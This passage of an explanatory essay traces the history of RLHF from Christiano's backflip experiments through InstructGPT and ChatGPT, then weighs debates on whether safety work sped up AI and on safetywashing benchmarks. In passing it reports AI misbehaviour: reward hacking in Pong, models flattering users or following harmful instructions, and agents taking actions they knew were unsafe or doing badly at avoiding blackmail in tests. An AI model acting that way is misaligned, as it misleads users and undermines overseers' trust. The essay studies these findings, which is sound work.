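Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The model is trained to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73) = 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln(0.27) = 1.31.

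Training then changes the scores in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. A choice of A widens the gap between the two scores with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model had given to B, while a choice of B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. The less expected choice therefore has nearly three times as much effect. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

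People sometimes click on the wrong clip. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95. It also reduces the effect of a single mistake. A careless click on a pair with a gap of 10 would produce a loss of about 10 without the adjustment, but about 3 with it.

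### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper. They hid the real score from the system, so it could learn what to do only from people's choices between pairs of video clips. Most of these people were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They usually took three to five seconds to compare a pair.

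With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which needed 5,500 comparisons each. The system learned a good deal on most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a comparable system trained on the real score. That score rewards passing other cars, which a beginner rarely manages by accident, whereas people gave credit for progress toward passing them.

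The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic.

One failure was especially relevant to safety. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what they wanted. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. This is reward hacking of a learned reward rather than a written one. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

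The results were also progress on scalable oversight, one of the five "Concrete Problems". They made human judgement affordable, at least for games. The researchers estimated that the computing for an Atari game cost about $25, and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

Christiano and colleagues presented their work as both safe and useful. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems" for the concern that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. They also wrote that overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals would "greatly expand the possible impact" of deep reinforcement learning, which gave readers with no interest in Bostrom a good reason to use the method.

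### From summaries to ChatGPT

Language was the obvious next step, since a good answer or summary is even harder to define than a backflip. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that an early prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to continue. OpenAI formed a larger team the following year. Its first results appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), whose lead author was Daniel Ziegler, the engineer who had left his doctorate at Stanford to work on safety. People preferred the system's summaries to those of a model trained only on examples, and even to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

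The system had learned to copy whole sentences because the people comparing summaries, known as labellers, liked copied sentences. The researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained their labellers much more carefully. They answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room and checked how often the labellers agreed with them. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

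Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They scored each model by how often people preferred its summary to the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, won 61 per cent of the time after training on the comparisons. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43 per cent of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, as the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and controlling for this lowered their success rate by about 5 percentage points.

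They also had to stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so they subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model they had started with:

R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models give to that answer, and β sets the penalty's strength. If β is 0.1 and the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to give an answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(10), or about 0.23. The penalty reduces the reward for a strange answer with a high score, because the original model would hardly ever have written it.

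Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misalignment had partly motivated their methods. They explained that a summariser's invented facts are easy to spot, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

OpenAI then applied the method to its customers' requests. Its large language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which started telling the story when given the same request.

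OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three stages. First, the model learned to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking nine answers at once is efficient because it produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Third, the language model answered about 31,000 other prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

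The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests.

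OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, people also wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

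Developers have since added other kinds of feedback. One of Anthropic's founders says the company wrote down a set of principles and had a language model judge answers against them, much like answering a multiple-choice exam. In 2025 and 2026, developers also relied heavily on rewards based on results that software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. They still use human preferences to help train qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as tone and helpfulness.

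### Why should altruists do work that industry wants?

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and effective altruist, asked Dario Amodei why anyone needed to do this kind of research for altruistic reasons, since companies already wanted AI systems to do what people intended. Kaufman describes the discussion, which took place soon after the backflip paper came out, in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017).

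Amodei replied that safety research is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. There were also many more promising ideas than researchers to explore them, so which ideas got explored depended largely on what individual researchers found interesting. He thought goals had received too little attention. An intelligent system has to predict what will happen, choose actions and pursue complex goals, but most research had dealt with prediction and action in tasks with simple goals, such as winning at Go. If AGI arrived while people were still new to specifying complex goals, they might get them wrong.

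The argument about investment is sound for some projects. Suppose a project costs $3 million, will earn a company $2 million in the next few years, and will eventually bring $20 million of benefits to everyone else. A company interested only in profit would refuse to pay for it, so an altruist could do a great deal of good by funding it. But if the company expects to earn $5 million, it has good reason to fund the project itself, and an altruist who pays for it mainly makes it happen sooner.

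RLHF seems to have moved from the first situation to the second. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported that the final stage of training their largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. They recommended investing more in aligning existing models because, for their customers' tasks, this was more cost-effective than training larger ones, which is a reason a company could act on without any concern for humanity.

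Amodei's reply also didn't mention that making AI more profitable through safety research may attract money and bring AGI sooner. He told Kaufman that the risk would be much higher if AGI came quickly, because people would have less time to make balanced progress. By his reasoning, useful safety work could do harm if it sped up AI enough.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano addressed this objection in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and stood by the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it on those judgments.

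He had always expected the basic method to have problems. People may be unable to judge the consequences of a complicated action, and a system could behave well during training and then act against them too quickly for anyone to respond. He hoped to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue with one another to help a human judge. But these remedies also need systems that can learn from expensive human judgements, so he wanted to make the basic method work first.

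Christiano also thought this would make the case for further research more convincing, because most audiences would be unimpressed to hear that RLHF couldn't solve some speculative problem if nobody had built RLHF or observed the problem. The reasoning behind "Concrete Problems" was similar, but Christiano stated the larger fear openly, referring to the problems "that will ultimately kill us".

Christiano offered what he called a wild guess about the harm. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. But he gave no calculation for the percentage, and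 he had an obvious interest in its being small.

He argued that companies gained little from RLHF at the time because simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that as it became more valuable, other people would have become more likely to develop it anyway. He also doubted that delay would make anyone safer. Holding back methods that made AI useful might lead people to underestimate what it could do, then invest very quickly once they found out. He expected most of the best safety research to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study serious failures directly.

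Christiano wanted researchers to show that their work dealt with an important failure, and he did not claim that every improvement to RLHF was progress on alignment. Good examples would be training a system to answer correctly when people can't judge its answers, or finding cases where a model's answers leave out something it has learned.

InstructGPT's training worked as Ouyang and colleagues intended, but it did not produce a safe model. They had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and they found that the model usually followed harmful instructions. When they asked for biased text, it produced more toxic answers than GPT-3. It also hedged on simple questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly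 because they had told the contractors to reward humility, which taught the model to sound careful even when its answer was wrong.

Some critics feared that RLHF would hide such problems by teaching models to avoid only behaviour that looks bad. Christiano answered that researchers could still study models trained without it. They could also deliberately train a model with weak supervision, then have better-informed people check what it had learned. These methods make it possible to study the problem, but a company with a product to sell may not use them.

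### The $10 billion objection

Christiano's sharpest critic, a commenter on his post, thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT's effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

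Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, partly because he was thinking of investment in OpenAI, while the commenter meant all company and government spending on AI in 2023, which might be $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. He estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The commenter's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. The commenter also worried that a race between two huge companies would make AI harder to regulate.

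Both were guessing informally, and neither had measured how much ChatGPT increased investment. Some of the money also came before ChatGPT and helped fund it. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* says in its headline that Sam Altman built the technology "with billions from Microsoft".

People dispute how much credit RLHF deserves for ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy for the public to use and was designed for conversation, while OpenAI's earlier models were mostly for software developers. The underlying models had also improved since GPT-3, but many people hadn't noticed. Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models and that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. But he also said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more aligned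 with what people wanted to do with it, so by his account the training deserves some of the credit, along with the chat interface.

Christiano believed that training on good examples of conversation would have had a very similar effect. The results for InstructGPT cast some doubt on this. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the finished model to one that had only learned to imitate good answers about 73 per cent of the time, and to the original GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. By the formula for comparisons, these are gaps of about 1 point and 1.7 points. On this very rough scale, reinforcement learning from comparisons accounted for more than half of the improvement over GPT-3.

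That doesn't settle what would have happened to ChatGPT. People may prefer one answer to another without the difference being large enough to affect whether they use the product. Christiano was also comparing RLHF with a stronger alternative than the InstructGPT experiment did. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had offered a model trained to imitate the answers people had rated most highly, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF improved on it only modestly.

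The commenter also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for aggressive replies in early 2023. Relying on another user's guess, the commenter assumed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and concluded that companies needed the method to make a chatbot they could sell. But others replied that Microsoft might have just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not. Bing could also search the web, which gave users new ways to manipulate it. The commenter's best point is probably that ratings on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. RLHF may have been more valuable for preventing embarrassing answers than for improving good ones.

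### Would someone else have developed RLHF?

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, Christiano and his colleagues are responsible for ChatGPT's effects only to the extent that nobody else would have developed the method in time. People often describe Christiano as the inventor of RLHF, which makes him look more responsible for those effects. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as the person who had led its invention, and NIST, the US standards agency, credits him with pioneering a foundational safety technique.

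The research record supports Christiano's view that others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and said they followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was making it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. By 2019, other groups had used human feedback to train systems for translation and dialogue, and one had trained a summariser on 2,500 human ratings. Even if RLHF had stayed at OpenAI's safety team, other researchers would have had most of what they needed to develop it.

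But laboratories that had the pieces would not necessarily have built a product with them. The commenter claimed that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The gap was about two and a half years, which slightly strengthens the point. DeepMind did train a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback in 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger project on language models, had moved there. The early use of RLHF at these laboratories therefore doesn't show that people unconnected with Christiano's team would have done the same.

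Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and suggested that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning and liked to build useful things. The commenter objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems", so he is a poor example of someone outside the community that produced it.

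The commenter also accused the method's defenders of inconsistency. Before ChatGPT, some had argued that their work was important because it might not happen without them, but afterward they said that others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. He thought developing it earlier was valuable because researchers could start sooner on the harder problems.

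This position is consistent, but it implies that the benefit was limited as well as the harm. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, the commercial advantage and the head start for safety both lasted about two years. The outcome depends on whether commercial developers or safety researchers made better use of that time. Christiano conceded that the best argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well even with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected techniques such as debate to become interesting with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have worked on something else until larger models arrived, so part of the head start was wasted.

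RLHF may not have brought much commercial gain before 2022 either, because OpenAI's earlier models trained on feedback had caused far less excitement than ChatGPT. Both sides' estimates of the harm depend on how soon a competitor would have released a similar chatbot, and we can't tell that from the history of RLHF. Somebody would probably have made language models follow instructions within a few years, since customers wanted it and the basic idea was public, but it is much less certain that they would have done so by November 2022.

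### Safety as a reason to build larger models

People arguing over ChatGPT take the large language model as given and consider what RLHF added. In the filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, one founder draws a much stronger connection. The founder says RLHF on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for the method to work, and calls this an "intertwinement" of safety and scaling that the company still believes in.

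Safety was an argument for choosing language models in particular. Another founder recalls a common fear that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with people. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing would have to pick up a lot of what people leave unsaid. Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips seems less likely if the machine understands what its owner meant, although it could understand and still not do it.

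If the founder is right, safety research helped create the model as well as making it easier to sell, and Christiano's estimate of a few days could be much too low for the group as a whole. Christiano partly agrees. He thought the strongest case that safety researchers had done harm was their involvement in training language models, and that RLHF itself mattered less.

But "the whole reason" is probably an exaggeration. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, for ordinary work on language. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that Alec Radford had introduced the training method behind the GPT models at OpenAI without any connection to alignment. Better performance was also reason enough for a company to build larger models. Anthropic's founders have an interest in the safety explanation because their company builds some of the world's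 most powerful AI systems and says it does so to make AI safer.

The founders also say that Amodei's safety team at OpenAI researched scaling partly because they thought forecasting AI progress would help people take them, and safety, seriously. Predicting how much better the next model would be could win the team credibility, but those predictions were just as useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for one.

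## Did the framing weaken the original concern?

As people got better at presenting safety as ordinary machine learning, it became easier to work on safety without thinking about catastrophe. Dilution, meaning the loss of that original concern as a field or its name widens, could happen in three ways. Researchers could choose problems that are easy to publish on but matter little for catastrophe. People could use "AI safety" so broadly that it no longer refers to the original concern. Companies could gain a reputation for safety from work they would have done anyway. Not everyone considers the widening a loss, and some researchers think the focus on catastrophe is a mistake.

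### Problems that are easy to publish on

*The Field of AI Alignment* opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Researchers have a similar incentive to work on problems that have good benchmarks, whether or not the danger lies there, because reviewers want results they can check.

Gentle introductions to AI safety could have the same effect. A commenter on Gates and Burns's reading study accepted that texts milder than Cotra's and Carlsmith's might persuade more people, but thought those people might work on topics less relevant to human survival. Gates and Burns didn't track what their readers worked on afterwards, so this remains a guess.

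In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they help to prevent risks comparable to human extinction or worse. He also scored, on the same scale, how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
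|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding how a model reasons) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
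| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch's ranking is a poor result for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Robustness to unfamiliar data, which the paper called distributional shift and listed as one of its five problems, received the lowest score. So did preference learning, the research that produced RLHF. Side effects scored somewhat higher, but interpretability, which the 2016 paper covered in a single line, tied for the highest score. The ranking fits Olah's later view that the five problems were not really the right ones.

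Two years before ChatGPT was released, Critch objected to work on robustness and preference learning because companies already had strong reasons to do it. A technology company can't sell an unreliable product, so he expected progress on robustness mainly to help companies release AI sooner. He expected preference learning to model consumers just well enough to give them products they wanted and advertisements they would click on. He thought alignment research in general would also speed up the release of powerful systems, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them.

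Fairness scored 6 and accountability 8, so the ranking doesn't support the simpler complaint that present harms are a distraction. Critch reasoned that governments can only demand what seems technically possible. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily once researchers have published a solution. He therefore valued work on present systems when it made companies easier to govern, and gave it little credit when companies would have paid for it anyway.

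Critch called his scores entirely subjective and said he had made them with essentially no deference to other researchers. Christiano disputed them in the comments. Critch had assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, whereas Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose, for example, that a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year, and that robustness research doubles the rate for reliability.

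| The company releases the system when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | After 5 years, with reliability 5 | After 2.5 years, with reliability 5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 | After 5 years, with reliability 5 | After 3.3 years, with reliability 6.7 |

Under Critch's rule, the research leads to an earlier release but not a safer product, while under Christiano's, the release is earlier and the product is more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

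They also disagreed about where a catastrophe would come from. Christiano was worried about very competent systems trying to do things that nobody wants, and giving developers better control over their systems directly reduces that risk. Critch thought the most likely causes of extinction were different, such as many systems that each serve their own users well but together produce a world nobody can understand or govern. A reader who agrees with Christiano can regard robustness as central to preventing catastrophe, while one who agrees with Critch will think the same paper dilutes the original concern.

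*Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. It lists 35 per cent as being about interpretability, 19 per cent about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 per cent about alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, deal with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

These figures probably exaggerate how much researchers neglected catastrophic risk. An interpretability paper could be meant to help catch a deceptive model, and Critch ranked interpretability joint first. The count also covers peer-reviewed work, while AI companies and independent researchers publish much of their work elsewhere. Because the count is a single total for six years, it can't show whether interest in catastrophic risk fell.

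*Whose Safety?* makes a different main complaint, that safety research pays too little attention to harm to Black communities. Almost 94 per cent of the papers rely on automated metrics, and about 1 per cent study people. Hendrycks had recommended building the field on problems with numerical scores, but such a field can disappoint people who care about discrimination as well as those who care about extinction.

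Amodei addressed the worry about irrelevant work in 2017, when he told Wiblin that he would be content if his research proved to be only good machine learning. He reasoned that, in that case, nobody could have done useful safety work so early. He would have spent the time on another part of machine learning anyway, and people could work on safety later. If the research mattered, they would have a valuable head start.

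This is a good argument for someone whose alternative was ordinary machine learning, as Amodei's was. It is weaker for a researcher who would otherwise have studied power-seeking or deception, because an irrelevant problem would take time away from that work. The argument also requires irrelevant work to be harmless. Amodei told Wiblin that his research might speed up AI progress, but that the effect was probably minor. Critch's low scores depend on the effect being more serious.

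### A wider meaning for "AI safety"

Even if every researcher chose problems well, the field's name could still lose its meaning. In 2020, Critch advised people not to use "AI safety" as a synonym for preventing extinction, and to call that original concern "AI existential safety" instead. He expected the narrow meaning to disappear as safety research became more popular, and he didn't want discussions of extinction to get mixed up with discussions of self-driving car safety. He also thought the broad phrase was useful, because people who disagree about extinction can form alliances around it.

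A broad term makes it harder to find out what people think. For example, the AI Impacts surveys defined safety research so broadly that their results can't show how many supporters of that research were thinking of catastrophe.

The catastrophic meaning of "AI safety" came first, or at least very early. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls it the "Catastrophic Conception" and traces it back as far as the phrase itself. The paper finds the same priority in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of safety research, even though their main text left out extinction, so a careful reader could evidently still recognise the concern. But the paper does not favour restoring the narrow meaning, and it argues that the best definition would draw no sharp line between catastrophic harms and others.

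Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, go further and treat the narrow meaning of "AI safety" as the distortion. Kasirzadeh had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the paper calls that risk an important subject for research. But they argue that making its prevention the defining purpose of AI safety may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn those who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

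The review of what safety researchers study began with a search of two large research databases on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Removing duplicates left 2,666 papers. Tracing papers related to 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems" and the 2015 research agenda, added 117 more. Papers were then removed if they were not mainly about AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

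Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes classifiers that fail on corrupted images or learn from wrongly labelled examples. The next most common were a lack of monitoring, systems built to the wrong specification, and a lack of control, which includes goals that don't match human preferences. Unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks and changing data followed. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with work on agents that tamper with their rewards or resist correction. Most of the proposed solutions were algorithms tested on data, and about a tenth of the papers offered mathematical proofs.

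They conclude that AI safety continues the work of engineers who made aircraft, medicines and nuclear power safer. On this view, the engineering framing accurately described what most of the field was already doing, and defining AI safety more broadly corrects a recent and misleading emphasis on extinction.

The review shows that a large body of practical research exists and that the researchers behind it say they want AI to be safe. It is weaker evidence about what "AI safety" means, because the search terms partly determined the answer. A search for machine learning papers containing "robust" will find many about noise and outliers. Researchers were doing such work long before most of them called it AI safety, so the practice can be older than the worry about superintelligence even if the phrase "AI safety" is not.

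The sample also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where people worried about catastrophe have published much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, and also that their search stopped in 2023, before most of the field's recent growth. And a count of papers can't show that talk of extinction kept anyone away. The best support for that claim comes from people such as Hobbhahn, who found that academics took him less seriously when he opened with existential risk.

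Broadening the field need not reduce the amount of work on catastrophic risk. Suppose that 50 out of 100 safety researchers study catastrophic risk, and that ten years later 150 out of 1,000 do. Their share has fallen from 50 to 15 per cent, but their number has tripled. Someone who fears that newcomers will take the jobs, money and attention will care about the share, while someone who mainly wants the work done will care about the number. Nobody seems to have measured both over time. Published research does still discuss catastrophic risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and found that only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk, as well as words for technical bugs and unfamiliar data.

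### Reputations for safety

Companies can also benefit from a meaning of "safety" that includes reliability and helpfulness, because they can then describe a better product as a safer one. Safetywashing is presenting work that mainly improves capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily safety benchmarks allow this. The idea came from Hendrycks, who had earlier promoted benchmarks as a way to draw researchers into safety.

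They first gave each language model a single score for general capability. To calculate it, they adjusted the models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics to a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

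Next, they checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low.

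| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
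| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. This shouldn't reassure anyone, because more capable models did worse on some of the other benchmarks. They knew more about ethics, but they were also more likely to flatter users and knew more about making weapons.

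Small choices in how researchers calculate a score can make the difference. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two parts, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that always says it is 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always says 80 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

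Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons people mistake capability work for safety work. Readers tend to assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers also describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants, as Open Philanthropy had feared after the 2015 competition. As an example of misuse, Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported a question-answering test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included it only for comparison with a test of bias.

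The study shows that safetywashing is possible, but not how often companies do it deliberately or whether it improves their reputations. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Researchers can learn something from almost any benchmark by comparing one model's results before and after applying a new safety method. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they found that researchers tend to abandon this practice once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report how closely it tracks capability.

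"Safetywashing" doesn't blame only the engineering framing. It criticises research that patches flaws in current systems, but also "alignment theory", which starts from the largest risks and works back to experiments. Scalable oversight, for example, became popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were among the people most likely to worry about superintelligence. Yet scores on both of the scalable oversight benchmarks the study tested correlated closely with general capability. Evidently, researchers who fear catastrophe can still do capability research and call it safety.

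Later work suggests that the problem varies with the benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, mostly on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Models with more general knowledge were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but not consistently safer. They did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), though this correlation was weaker in a group of 40 models (−0.16).

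Wang and colleagues also found that agent-safety benchmarks give conflicting results. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst for recognising harmless behaviour. The harmful-task benchmark counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. On another measure, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models tested. A company could therefore choose the benchmark on which its model scores best.

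Two other surveys also separate safety from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that the two are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. It also describes several benchmarks in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe but took it anyway. Ren and colleagues had found a similar gap between knowing about ethics and behaving well.

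Companies still use benchmark results to show that their models are safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that major laboratories often present these results as signs of progress when they release a model. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks that their designers specified in advance. Only two were designed to discover entirely unforeseen behaviour, and 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Good results on most of these benchmarks would therefore reveal little about whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

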